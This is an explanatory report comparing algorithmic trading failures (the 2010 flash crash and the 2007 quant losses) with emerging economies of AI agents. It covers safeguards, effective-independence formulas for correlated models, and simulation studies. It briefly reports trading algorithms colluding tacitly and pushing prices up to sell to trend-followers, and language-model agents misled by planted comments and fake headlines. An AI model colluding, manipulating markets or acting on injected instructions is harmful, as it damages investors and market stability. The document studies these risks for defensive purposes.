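# Lessons of algorithmic trading failures for economies of interacting AI agents

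## Automated trading failures and the economies AI agents are entering

Algorithmic trading uses computer programs to decide when to buy or sell financial assets, at what price and in what quantity, and to send the orders without a person approving each one. Such programs have done much of the trading on large stock and futures markets for about two decades. Several times, prices collapsed or a single firm lost a very large sum within minutes. Regulators and exchanges responded with automatic pauses in trading, switches that cut off one firm, rules for cancelling trades, requirements for detailed records and testing, and legal duties for firms that give others access to the market.

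AI agents, a newer kind of program, now do some of the same work. An AI agent is a system that runs on an AI model and acts by itself, for example by placing orders, making payments, sending messages or running code. When many agents working for different parties trade, hire, negotiate or share resources with one another, they form an agent economy. Large agent economies barely exist yet, so most of the evidence about how they might fail has to come from other fields. Finance has a long and unusually well-documented record of failures in automated trading.

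### How an electronic market works

An exchange accepts orders under published rules and matches buyers with sellers. It keeps unfilled orders in an order book, which lists the price and quantity of each. A limit order sets the worst price the trader will accept, and it goes into the book if nobody will trade at that price. A market order trades at the best price available at that moment. On Globex, the electronic platform of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), orders at better prices trade first, and among orders at the same price the earliest trades first. Anyone can see how much others are bidding and asking near the last price, but not who they are.

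Most people cannot send orders directly to an exchange, so they use a broker, which holds their account and passes on their orders. A broker is one kind of access provider, meaning a party whose service an agent needs in order to act. Other kinds include model providers, cloud hosts, payment networks and marketplaces.

Buyers and sellers rarely arrive at the same moment, so a market maker trades with both. It offers to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, and earns the difference. Market makers try to hold little, because whatever they hold can fall in value.

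Liquidity is a market's capacity to absorb orders without a large change in price. A large sale barely moves the price if thousands of buy orders are waiting just below it, but if few are waiting, the same sale uses up the orders at one price after another and pushes the price down.

Clearing happens after a trade. A clearing house becomes the buyer to the seller and the seller to the buyer, collects collateral from both, and ensures that the money and the asset change hands.

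### The crash of 6 May 2010

The main account of that afternoon is a joint report by the staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published about five months later. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report's timeline and adds an analysis of each trading account's transactions in the market where the trouble began.

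Traders were nervous well before anything went wrong. In the statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) attributed much of this nervousness to worsening economic news from Europe. He noted that by mid-afternoon sellers were having trouble finding buyers.

At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. The company already owned shares and wanted to hedge against a further fall. The press identified the company as Waddell & Reed, according to the blog post *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010).

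The company used a program that aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, with no limit on price or time. If 10,000 contracts had changed hands in the last minute, the program would aim to sell 900 in the next. This rule is sensible enough on a quiet day, since heavy volume usually means there are plenty of buyers. But volume also rises when traders quickly resell the same contracts to one another, and then the rule fails. Selling raised volume, which made the program sell faster.

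Suppose each contract the fund sold changed hands *n* times within a minute. Each sale would then add *n* to the volume, and the program would respond by selling 0.09*n* more contracts in the next minute. The loop could sustain itself without other trading only if *n* were above eleven. It did not need to reach that threshold to do damage, because there was plenty of other trading. Volume over the whole of 6 May was more than double the average of the previous three days.

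The first buyers were mostly traders who did not intend to keep what they bought. Kirilenko and colleagues classed 16 of more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders, meaning the most active of the accounts that buy and sell all day while holding very little. These 16 accounts had made up about 34% of trading volume over the preceding three days. Their combined net position never exceeded about 4,000 contracts, and the nearly 200 slower market makers together never went above 1,500, so neither group could take on anything close to 75,000.

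High-frequency traders bought from the long-term sellers until they held as much as they were willing to, then resold, competing with those same sellers for the remaining buyers. They also traded rapidly among themselves, passing contracts around before anyone who meant to keep them stepped in. During the fall, long-term sellers sold roughly 34,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. Much of the difference probably went to arbitrageurs, who bought the cheap futures and at the same moment sold shares or index funds. Their trades carried the selling pressure from the Chicago futures market into the stock market.

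By 2:45 p.m. the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Shortly before 2:45:28 the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 more using aggressive orders, which trade immediately at the available price, and prices dropped further. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts then remained in the E-mini book, less than 1% of the depth at the start of the day. The exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds, which stopped the fall, and the futures price steadied and began to rise.

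Individual shares were still falling. Many small investors had left stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell if a price drops to a set level, and the falling prices now triggered these orders in a market with few buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Some shares sold for one cent. InvestmentNews' *SEC bans stub quotes blamed for flash-crash losses* (2010) explains that market makers had to post both a buying and a selling price, and that some met this duty with placeholder quotes of a penny or of thousands of dollars, at which nobody expected to trade. Once the serious bids were gone, sell orders were filled at the placeholder prices. The SEC banned the practice that December. According to InvestmentNews, the rout briefly erased $862 billion in value.

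By 3:08 p.m., 36 minutes after the fund's first sale, the E-mini was almost back where it had started, and most shares had recovered too. That evening the exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades. The episode gave its name to the flash crash, a type of event in which prices fall very fast, mainly because of how traders interact rather than news about value, and largely recover soon after.

### What caused it

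The CFTC and SEC staffs concluded that a large sale, carried out with no regard to price, had hit a market that was already volatile and short of buyers. Chilton summarized it as "There was no one culprit." By this account, the size of the order, the rule that executed it, and the state of the market that day all mattered.

The public suspected the high-frequency traders, and Kirilenko and colleagues tested whether these traders had behaved differently during the fall. They related second-by-second changes in the traders' holdings on 3, 4 and 5 May to price changes in the same second and the previous twenty, then checked whether the relationship shifted on 6 May while prices were dropping. It hardly shifted for high-frequency traders but did for ordinary market makers, as one would expect if they were running out of capacity to bear risk.

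Textbook market makers buy when others sell, which cushions a fall. The high-frequency traders instead tended, over a few seconds, to buy as prices rose and sell as they fell, including on calm days. On 3 to 5 May they accounted for 34% of all aggressive buying at the best selling price, but almost 58% of it in the last hundred contracts before that price moved up. They were quick to trade against offers that were about to go out of date. Other traders can absorb this in a deep market, but in a thin one it adds to the pressure on prices. Kirilenko and colleagues draw no causal conclusion from their regressions, because prices and holdings influence each other. The finding therefore does not settle whether these traders were to blame, but it does show that the crash required no change in their strategy.

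A model by Huang and Wang, which Kirilenko and colleagues draw on, may explain why the market had so little capacity to absorb the selling. In the model, standing ready to trade at all times costs money, so market makers choose to keep less capacity than a rare, very large sell order would need. When that order comes, buyers appear only after the price has dropped far enough to pay them for the risk, even though nobody in the model has made a mistake.

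Several analyses have challenged the official account. Nanex, a market data firm, argued that the fund's program could not have driven the price down because it never sent orders that would trade immediately. But Menkveld and Yueshen, who studied the program's trading, found that half its orders were market orders, which do trade immediately. They also suspected that the usual link between the futures and the matching index fund broke down during the crash. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara measured abnormally one-sided, "toxic" order flow in the hours beforehand, which would put the start of the trouble well before 2:32. Madhavan found that the exchange-traded funds with the worst prices were those whose trading was scattered over many venues. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, and argued that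 this had contributed to the crash. Anomalies in the market's data feeds also coincided closely with the start of the fall and with the recovery, but it is unresolved whether they were a cause or a symptom.

Most of these claims add to the staff account more than they contradict it. One-sided order flow, scattered trading venues and false orders can make a market fragile, but it can still take a $4.1 billion sale to trigger a crash. Only Nanex's objection would overturn the staff account, and the evidence on the fund's own orders goes against it. How much each cause contributed remains uncertain.

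No program had to malfunction for prices to collapse, which sets the episode apart from the brokerage Knight Capital's loss in 2012, when the firm's own software ran out of control.

### What AI agents add, and where they already operate

In a 2010 paper on automated trading, CME Group defined an algorithm as any "pre-defined step-by-step process used to accomplish a task". The fund's program fits this definition, because anyone who read the 9% rule could have worked out what the program would do. An AI agent is usually built around a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text, with added tools, memory and the ability to plan. It works in a loop, reasoning about the task, acting, and then taking in the result. The deployer, the person or firm that uses the agent to act on its behalf, can describe an aim in ordinary language instead of writing out the steps in advance.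 Two agents with the same aim may therefore take different steps, or they may take the same steps at the same time if they share a model and a news feed.

Retail stockbroking has the clearest numbers. In late May 2026 Robinhood, a US online broker, began to let customers connect their own AI agents to its app. The Information reported that July that the customer opens a dedicated account with a set amount of money in it, and the agent can then carry out a strategy there without a human approving each transaction. By early July customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts, against a customer base of 27.7 million. On 29 September Robinhood (2026) reported that over 150,000 customers had done so, about double the July figure and roughly half of one percent of its customers. This is a count of people who opened an account, but the risk to a market depends far more on how much money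 the agents control and how they trade.

The same evening, Robinhood announced a second product, Robinhood Agents, which is built into the app. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported that users would be able to choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models. A Chinese financial news report, 金融界's *Robinhood发布可离线自动交易的AI智能体，面向近3000万普通投资者* (2026), lists three models: GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.8. If the product becomes popular, a great many accounts will depend on a few models. Some features were still planned at the time of the announcement, including "Loops", which would let an agent repeat an options strategy while its owner is offline, and weekend share trading, which Robinhood expected to start in early 2027.

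Other firms are moving in the same direction. Crowdfund Insider's *A New Era of Trading* lists Webull, Public.com and eToro as offering related services, and mentions that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase announced "Coinbase for Agents" in June. It does not list older brokers such as Schwab. As of mid-2026, professional trading firms appeared more cautious than the retail apps. In *Agents of change* (2026), Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England told a central bankers' forum that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly.

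Payments are further behind. According to Breeden, shoppers and merchants had so far used agents mainly for recommendations, with a human still making the purchase. But *Robinhood Launches AI Agent Accounts for Automated Trading and Payments* (Kirui, 2026) reported that Robinhood's May launch also covered purchases, and that Mastercard and the bank Santander had successfully tested a payment that an AI agent carried out from end to end, though this is still far from routine use. Technology firms and payment companies are each developing protocols (shared technical rules) for agents that pay, and Breeden worried that the result would be closed systems that cannot deal with one another. It is also unsettled how a person gives an agent valid consent for a whole series of purchases, and who bears the loss from a mistaken one.

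Protocols for communication are more advanced. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets authorised agents use outside data and services, and Robinhood's customers used it to connect their agents. Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents message each other. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, treats the two standards as signs that a new economic layer is forming. In one of its scenarios, two personal assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation. One pays the other to give way, and the one that gives way can spend the payment on a later request that matters more to its user. Marketplaces like this, where every party is an agent, are mostly still proposals. Tomašev and colleagues expect them to emerge largely by accident and to be "permeable", so that trouble inside could spill into the ordinary economy, and they cite the 2010 Flash Crash as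 a warning.

Researchers have begun to study crowds of agents in simulation. The Bank of England, the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements are running experiments together to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, first measured how three language models handled a single shareholding. All three sold everything after one fake headline, and did so again when given the fake press release that in 2000 had cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion of its value in 16 minutes. Wang and Saxena then filled a simulated market with agents that behaved as the models had. With 400 of them, the fake headline caused a crash in every run. In another set-up with no attacker, 400 agents that sold whenever prices fell deepened a crash from 9.2%, about the size of the 2010 crash,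 to 17.3%.

The number 400 should not be applied to real markets, because in the headline runs each agent sold its entire position in one order and all the orders arrived within a single decision cycle. Robinhood's 150,000 customers presumably own different shares and give their agents different instructions. Still, the models' reactions to the fake news were measured, not assumed. In June 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC chair 13 questions about the same risk, asking about correlated decisions and herding among AI trading agents.

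Breeden raised the possibility that markets with AI agents will need guardrails similar to circuit breakers, which pause or slow everyone once a measured quantity passes a threshold, or kill switches, which usually stop one agent or firm. One could ask the same about every safeguard that finance has built after its failures, and about settings well beyond finance. In 2010 the E-mini traded on a single platform, which could stop all trading in it at once. There was a price to measure, and records later tied each trade to an account. An economy in which agents hire one another, buy services, send messages and run code may have no such platform, price or records. Which safeguards would work there, and what would have to be in place first?

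## The argument from financial markets to agent economies

People who want to carry finance's safeguards over to AI agents rely on an argument that they rarely write out in full. It has three premises:

1. Automated trading failed because of speed, tight coupling, correlated response and thin liquidity.
2. Agent economies share these four features.
3. Halts, kill switches and the other safeguards limited the damage in finance.

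The conclusion is that the same safeguards will limit the damage among agents.

Systems are tightly coupled when a problem in one spreads to the next before anyone can intervene. Correlated response means many agents act the same way at once because they share models, data, instructions or positions.

The crash of 2010 supports most of premise 1, in that it was fast, it spread from futures into shares, and buyers were scarce. The evidence for correlated response is weaker. An article from the London School of Economics (LSE) quotes an explanation that "a lot of algorithms with similar settings" triggered one another. Trading records show that the 16 high-frequency accounts, taken together, sold as prices fell, but not whether their settings were alike. The four features also need not appear together, since Knight Capital's loss in 2012, for example, involved no correlated response.

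### Who draws the analogy

*Virtual Agent Economies* makes the fullest case for premise 2. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents deal with one another. They describe these economies by origin and permeability. Someone may design a sandbox economy, or it may emerge by accident as firms adopt agents. Its permeability is how far events inside it affect the ordinary economy and vice versa. A fully permeable sandbox economy that emerged by accident is the existing economy with agents in it.

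They also expect "high-frequency negotiation". Once most people have an assistant that bargains for them, each person may want one that bargains faster, and ordinary purchases could then become a race for speed, as trading did. They link interacting algorithms to the 2010 crash, citing a 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues on the risks of multi-agent systems, among other works. They propose a remedy similar to finance's, in which automated overseers would freeze a malfunctioning agent or quarantine a transaction, and people would review only the hardest cases. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) borrows more directly from finance and proposes circuit breakers in tiers, from higher transaction costs for particular agents up to a pause on all non-essential agent activity.

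Other work covers coupling and correlation. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) argues that when many agents share an underlying model and their actions interact, the main danger comes from the population as a whole rather than any single deployment. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe three ways problems can spread between agents with no direct relationship. Agents may use the same faulty tool, trust a request from another organisation's agent too readily, or all act on a signal, such as a price or a reputation score, that their own actions then change. The third is the closest to the fund's feedback loop in 2010.

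Thin liquidity is the hardest feature to translate from financial markets to agent economies. In an example reported by IT Brew, former finance consultant Peter Atanasoff imagined a retailer's agent with a rule to order twelve months of stock from China at the best price it could find on a marketplace. If many retailers' agents did this at once, suppliers' spare capacity would be the scarce resource, and prices would jump as it ran out. Atanasoff noted that such marketplaces have no circuit breakers.

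### Are language-model agents too slow, or too sensible, to cause a crash?

Language models are slow by the standards of automated trading. The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) reports that high-frequency traders work in microseconds to milliseconds, while even small language models take hundreds of milliseconds to respond. Trading systems that need such speed therefore use fixed rules or very small neural networks for quick decisions. On this view, language-model agents could not repeat a crash in which the fastest accounts passed contracts to one another within seconds.

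But the fund's program in 2010 was not fast in this sense. It worked from a full minute of trading volume, so a language model that answers in half a second could easily do the same job. An agent's speed matters relative to that of the people who might stop it, and Breeden thinks it unrealistic to keep a person involved in everything agents do. Slowness also gives no protection if all the agents are slow, as they were in the crashes that Wang and Saxena simulated.

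Agents might instead make prices steadier. An opinion article from Advisor Perspectives (2026) says that nobody knows whether they will, but mentions research suggesting that agents could act more rationally than people and so produce fewer bubbles. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) supports this possibility. In its experimental markets, language models relied more on an asset's underlying value than people do, their strategies varied less, and they did not produce large bubbles. However, traders with similar strategies can all make the same mistake, and a market that avoids bubbles can still fall suddenly.

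In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested both possibilities in one simulated market. Over 100 rounds, an asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90, and they measured how much the price differed from it. As they replaced random traders with language models, the price stayed closer to the true value. They then showed every model eight comments per round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. With these comments, the pricing error grew as more models took part, reaching five to seven times the baseline when models did all the trading. One of the three models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time.

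The experiment's design partly explains both results. The models could see the true value, which no real trader can, and in the second test the comments included instructions to trade on a lower figure. Still, the experiment suggests that agents steady a market when their shared information is right and unsettle it when that information is wrong. Ross and colleagues also found that more capable models behaved more alike, so better models may not solve the problem. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), a simulation that the Bank of England and its partners are running, uses language models as portfolio managers and may give firmer evidence, though only for markets with a price.

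Another doubt is that agents which learn may fail in ways the financial record does not contain. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes simulations in which several algorithms traded on information about an asset's value. They used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the expected profit from each action in each situation and updates it with experience. The algorithms did not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. Yet when random trading was either very light or very heavy, they traded less aggressively than competitors would and earned more. When it was light, they had learned that aggressive trading brought retaliation, and when it was heavy, bad early experiences had led them to avoid aggressive trades, which Goldstein calls "artificial stupidity". A version that could plan ahead pushed the price up and then sold to traders who followed the trend.

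A trading halt triggered by sudden price falls would miss tacit collusion, even though such collusion lowers liquidity and so makes the market more vulnerable to crashes. Q-learning programs are much simpler than language models, so it is unclear how far language-model agents would collude in the same way.

### The missing premise

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. The five-second pause in 2010 relied on a single platform and on buyers who came back, and an agent economy may have neither. The argument needs a fourth premise, that the conditions which made the safeguards work in finance also hold among agents. There are six:

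1. **A common measured signal** is a number that everyone can see and that moves when something goes wrong. In finance this is the price, and it let exchanges fix a trigger in advance.
2. **A point every order must pass** is a place where an operator can hold or refuse any order. Without one, a halt may only move the activity elsewhere.
3. **Identified participants** are traders whom someone can tie to a real person or firm. This let brokers know whom to cut off, and let investigators study the 2010 crash account by account.
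4. **Records that can be reversed** allow an authority to undo a completed transaction. In 2010 this spared sellers from having to accept one cent a share.
5. **Software that stays fixed between tests** will behave as it did when someone last checked it. The fund's 9% rule never changed, so a test in a thin market could have exposed the flaw.
6. **Outside buyers with a view of value** are people or firms that took no part in the selling and have their own opinion of what the asset is worth. A pause helps because it gives them time to arrive.

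The table shows how four settings score against these conditions. A decentralised crypto exchange is software that lets people swap digital tokens without a company matching the orders. It runs on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain. In a code repository, a proposed change to the code is the equivalent of an order.

| Condition | Stock exchange | Decentralised crypto exchange | Marketplace where agents hire agents | Code repository shared by agents |
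|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common measured signal | Yes, the price | Yes, the price | Partly: jobs have prices, but no two jobs are the same | No, only substitutes such as failed tests |
| Point every order must pass | Mostly: each exchange controls its own orders, but shares trade on several | Partly: trades pass through the exchange's code, but often nobody can pause it | Yes on a single platform, no if agents deal directly | Yes, the host can refuse any change |
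| Identified participants | Yes, through brokers | No, mostly addresses without names | Only if the operator insists | Mostly, through accounts |
| Reversible records | Yes, for a short time | Rarely | Partly: payments, but not data already shared | Mostly: old code can return, but its effects may remain |
| Software fixed between tests | Mostly, though less so as AI agents join | Partly: the exchange's code often is, traders' programs are not | No | No |
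| Outside buyers | Usually | Usually | Few | Partly: maintainers can judge and repair the code |

These are judgements about typical set-ups, and individual platforms will differ. Even so, whether a platform has a price is a poor guide on its own. The crypto exchange has one but does badly on identity and reversal, while the code repository's host can block a change and restore an earlier version without any price.

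The safeguards also depend on different conditions. A market-wide halt needs a signal, a point of control and buyers who return. A kill switch needs a point of control and a way to tell one participant from another. Cancellation needs reversible records, and testing needs software that does not change after the test. Audit trails and liability are of little use if nobody can find out who acted. The argument may therefore succeed for one safeguard and fail for another in the same setting.

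Some limits do not require any of the six conditions. A deployer can cap how often its own agent acts and how much it spends, whatever other agents do, although Reid and colleagues warn that the right thresholds are hard to set. Meeting the conditions also does not guarantee that a limit will work. Wang and Saxena's simulated market had a price and a single place to trade, but the trading pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks did not start in any of 300 runs with a fake headline.

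A more modest version of the analogy avoids some of these difficulties. The newsletter author meelod argues in *Useful Is Not Governable* that the lesson of finance is to have controls in place before a failure, not that AI needs a literal circuit breaker. But this version leaves open which controls to build.

### Who could supply the conditions

Whether a setting meets the conditions depends heavily on who governs it. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation runs, systems that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. A stock exchange is in the second group, as would be a hiring marketplace with an operator and a rulebook. If the same agents met on the open internet, nobody would have the authority to make them identify themselves or to shut them all down. Payment networks already provide some of this identification.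 Since January 2026, some Australian cardholders have been able to let an agent buy things through Mastercard's Agent Pay, and the merchant, the merchant's bank and the cardholder's bank can all see that an agent made the purchase.

Outside buyers are harder to arrange. Goldstein expects people to remain in financial markets alongside AI traders because they have information the algorithms lack. In a marketplace for agents' services, a human client may know what a job is worth but usually has no reason to stand ready to take on work that other clients have abandoned.

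Tomašev and colleagues would build several of the six conditions into an agent economy from the start. Their designs include permanent digital identities for agents, signed credentials that record an agent's history, and ledgers that nobody can alter. They also raise the possibility of a legal ban on dealing with unregistered agents. These measures suit an economy that somebody designs. The researchers point out that no single actor controls how permeable an economy is when it grows by accident. Probably no single actor would control the six conditions either. For instance, a marketplace that requires registration could lose business to one that doesn't.

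## Correlated agents and the quant losses of August 2007

Records of the 2010 crash show fast traders selling together, but not whether their programs were alike. An earlier episode is better evidence of correlated response. In the week of 6 August 2007, many hedge funds that chose shares by computer lost large sums at the same time because they held much the same shares. The stock market as a whole looked fairly calm that week. Each firm ran its own programs, and there is little sign that any of them malfunctioned.

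### The week of 6 August

Most of these funds were market-neutral, meaning that each owned some shares (its long positions) and had borrowed and sold an equal value of others (its short positions). If the whole market falls, such a fund loses on its long positions and gains about as much on its short positions. Its profit depends only on the shares it owns doing better than the shares it has sold.

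Hedge funds rarely disclose what they hold, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, simulated a simple trading strategy on US share prices as a stand-in for the funds' own. Each day it bought the shares that had done worse than average the day before and sold short those that had done better. With *N* shares, the weight on share *i* was −(1/*N*)(*R*ᵢ − *R*ₘ), where *R*ᵢ is the share's return on the previous day and *R*ₘ is the average return. The weights add up to zero, which makes the portfolio market-neutral. The strategy earns money when the previous day's moves partly reverse.

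Before trading costs, this strategy earned an average of 1.38% a day in 1995 but only 0.13% in 2007, as more money went into trading the same reversals. Funds made up for shrinking profits by borrowing. Khandani and Lo calculated that by 2006 a fund needed leverage of about 8:1 to match the returns of 1998. At 8:1, $25 million of capital supports $100 million of long positions and $100 million of short ones, and every gain or loss is four times as large as in the unleveraged version.

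| Day in August 2007 | Without leverage | With 8:1 leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% |
| Whole week, daily returns added up | −0.43% | −1.72% |

The leveraged strategy lost a little over a quarter of its capital in three days and regained most of it on the fourth. Many real funds missed much of the rebound because they had cut their positions by Thursday night. The following week, the press reported that some of the industry's most reliable funds had lost between 5% and 30% so far that month.

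Khandani and Lo think that one or more large market-neutral portfolios were sold off in a hurry. The seller was probably a multi-strategy fund or bank trading desk that had lost money on mortgage-related investments and raised cash by selling what was easiest to sell. Closing such a portfolio means selling the long positions, which pushes their prices down, and buying back the short ones, which pushes theirs up. Any other fund with similar positions loses on both sides. By Wednesday evening those losses had probably reached limits set by the funds or their lenders, so the funds cut their own positions and caused Thursday's losses, a response Khandani and Lo call "both prudent and, unfortunately, disastrous."

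The evidence is indirect, and Khandani and Lo stress that they had no fund's records. But no news explained the first two days, and the quick rebound suggests that the sellers were selling because they needed cash, not because they had learned anything bad about the companies. Losses were also worst among mid-sized companies, where quant funds tended to trade. Their second paper, also called *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2011), used transaction data. Its simulations pointed to a 45-minute burst of selling on 1 August and a longer one on the morning of 6 August. Khandani and Lo also concluded that market makers temporarily withdrew capital starting on 8 August, so liquidity was thin when the funds needed it.

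### Why a price-based halt would have missed it

The S&P 500 rose on both 7 and 8 August. A fund that closes a market-neutral portfolio buys about as much as it sells, so some shares rise, others fall, and an index that contains both hardly moves. The index fell 2.95% on 9 August, perhaps partly because ordinary funds were also reducing risk, but this was well short of the 7% fall that now triggers the first market-wide pause in US share trading.

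Limits on individual shares would not have helped much either. The strategy's unleveraged loss of 2.83% on 8 August means that the shares it had sold short returned 2.83 percentage points more than the shares it held. A 1.4% rise in the first group and a 1.4% fall in the second would produce about that gap, and nobody would pause trading in a share for a move that small. The harm came from leverage and from many funds holding the same combination of positions.

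An exchange could have detected the problem only by tracking the return on that combination, and it had no way to know what the combination was. Even a market with public prices can therefore lack a useful trigger for a halt.

The overlap had also built up over years. When the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed in 1998, the same simulated strategy showed no disturbance. Khandani and Lo suggest that by 2007 more money was in such strategies, leverage was higher, and more firms held both shares and credit investments, so trouble in one could force sales in the other.

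### Same model, same data, same positions

AI agents can act alike for at least three reasons. If they run on the same model, they may misread a headline in the same way. If they run on different models but use the same data, a false report can reach all of them. If they hold the same positions, one agent's forced sale causes losses for the rest, however they reason. Outside finance, the equivalent of a shared position might be dependence on one supplier or one piece of software.

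August 2007 mainly shows the effect of shared positions. On the Tuesday, the funds lost money on what they already owned, without needing to react to anything. Shared data helps explain why they owned similar things. Khandani and Lo point out that the funds searched the same historical prices and found the same patterns, and that many bought risk-management software from the same few vendors. Once losses mounted, the funds also followed similar rules for cutting risk.

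Research on AI agents has concentrated on shared models. Economists call widespread reliance on one algorithm "algorithmic monoculture". Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in 2021 that it can leave society worse off even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than any alternative, because everyone who uses it makes the same mistakes. This problem differs from the one in 2007, and a remedy for one may not work for the other.

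### How many independent agents?

A simple formula shows how much correlation matters. Suppose each of *N* agents makes an error with variance σ², and any two agents' errors have correlation *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The variance of their average error is

σ² × [1 + (*N* − 1)*r*] / *N*.

For *n* unrelated agents it would be σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent agents:

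*n* = *N* / [1 + (*N* − 1)*r*].

This equals *N* when *r* is 0 and 1 when *r* is 1. For any positive *r*, it never exceeds 1/*r*, however many agents there are. With a correlation of 0.2, ten agents are equivalent to about 3.6 independent ones, and a million are equivalent to just under five.

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), researchers had ten AI forecasters bet on 50 questions at a time. Each forecaster started with $100, saw the current market price, and bet only when its confidence in an answer exceeded that price. The correlation between their errors was 0.70, so the ten were equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.70), or about 1.4, independent forecasters, and adding more would barely raise that number. Very often all ten were right or all ten were wrong, which would almost never happen if they were independent. The researchers attribute the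 similarity to preference optimization, a stage of training that steers models towards answers people like. Seeing the same market price may also explain some of it.

The same pattern appeared in other tests with different models and tasks. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine language models as judges of answers on language-reasoning tests. The first five supplied 90% of the independence that all nine achieved. On two of the three test sets, the best single model beat the panel.

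*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compared four Claude models and two Qwen models on events from the prediction market Polymarket. The correlation was higher for events after the models' training data ended, which the researchers think may reflect a shared tendency to fall back on base rates. If so, agents may be most alike in unfamiliar situations.

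| Study | Models | Correlation of errors | Effective number | Maximum for any number of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* | 10 | 0.70 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, before training cutoff | 6 | 0.42 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
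| *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, after training cutoff | 6 | 0.62 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

These figures probably overstate the similarity between models. A truly surprising event makes every careful forecaster wrong, which raises the correlation even if they reasoned separately. The human figures of 0.1 to 0.3 suggest that such surprises explain only part of the correlation between models, although they come from other questions. Models that make the same forecasting error also do not necessarily make the same trade.

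Ross and colleagues came closer to measuring trades. They gave seven language models 64 market scenarios that varied the gap between price and value, the recent trend, volatility and analysts' views. They removed the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between price and value, since traders who agree in correcting a wrong price do no harm, and compared the rest across all 21 pairs of models. Pairs of more capable models behaved more alike, and capability explained roughly half of the variation in similarity between pairs. Whether the two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Averaging over any number of such models could remove only about half of a single model's variance.

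Seven models is a small sample, and each appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent evidence. The link with capability is probably less certain than the reported significance levels imply. However, the link agrees with earlier work that Ross and colleagues cite, in which more capable models more often made the same mistakes as each other on ordinary test questions.

*Unanimously Bullish* (2026) also cites some evidence from real markets that trading in companies that are hard to analyse became more one-sided after ChatGPT's launch. By contrast, the European Central Bank found that language-model agents in simulated markets were less coordinated, though also less predictable, than systems that learn by trial and error, according to Digital Watch's *European Central Bank examines systemic risks linked to AI-driven finance*. How alike agents are may therefore depend heavily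 on what they are compared with.

Project Logos, the central banks' simulation, should help here because it compares language-model portfolio managers with fixed-rule managers under the same conditions. The researchers also plan to examine whether stress amplifies correlated decisions and which interventions change them. BIS still listed the project as ongoing in June 2026.

### Shared opinions and simultaneous selling

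Agents with similar opinions do not necessarily all sell at once. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, separated similar opinions from simultaneous selling in a simulation of automated wealth management. Clients' agents held 5% of a market of 20 large US shares, whose underlying returns came from real data for 1990 to 2022. The agents relied on five AI providers in proportion to worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, when the largest provider had an 80.5% share. Each agent formed a view of the shares, chose a portfolio, ran a risk check every day and traded immediately. Half of the agents had a risk check that cut holdings when volatility rose, and 30% had one that halved holdings after a loss of 15%.

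The agents' opinions were equivalent to those of about two independent investors under the effective-number formula, however many clients there were. Splitting the clients evenly among an unlimited number of providers would raise that number only to 3.5, because the opinions of models from different companies are also correlated.

Kohli then measured the worst 1% of the five-day market moves that the agents caused. These falls averaged at least 1.4% of the index when agents held 5% of the market, and grew as agents held more. They did not grow when fewer providers served the clients, because shared opinions mostly move money between shares. An agent that favours one share usually buys it by selling another. The whole market falls when agents reduce their total holdings together, and in the simulation the risk checks made them do so. The agents' speed also deepened the falls, which were 1.5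 to 1.9 times as large as under a traditional automated adviser that held the same opinions but reviewed each client once a month.

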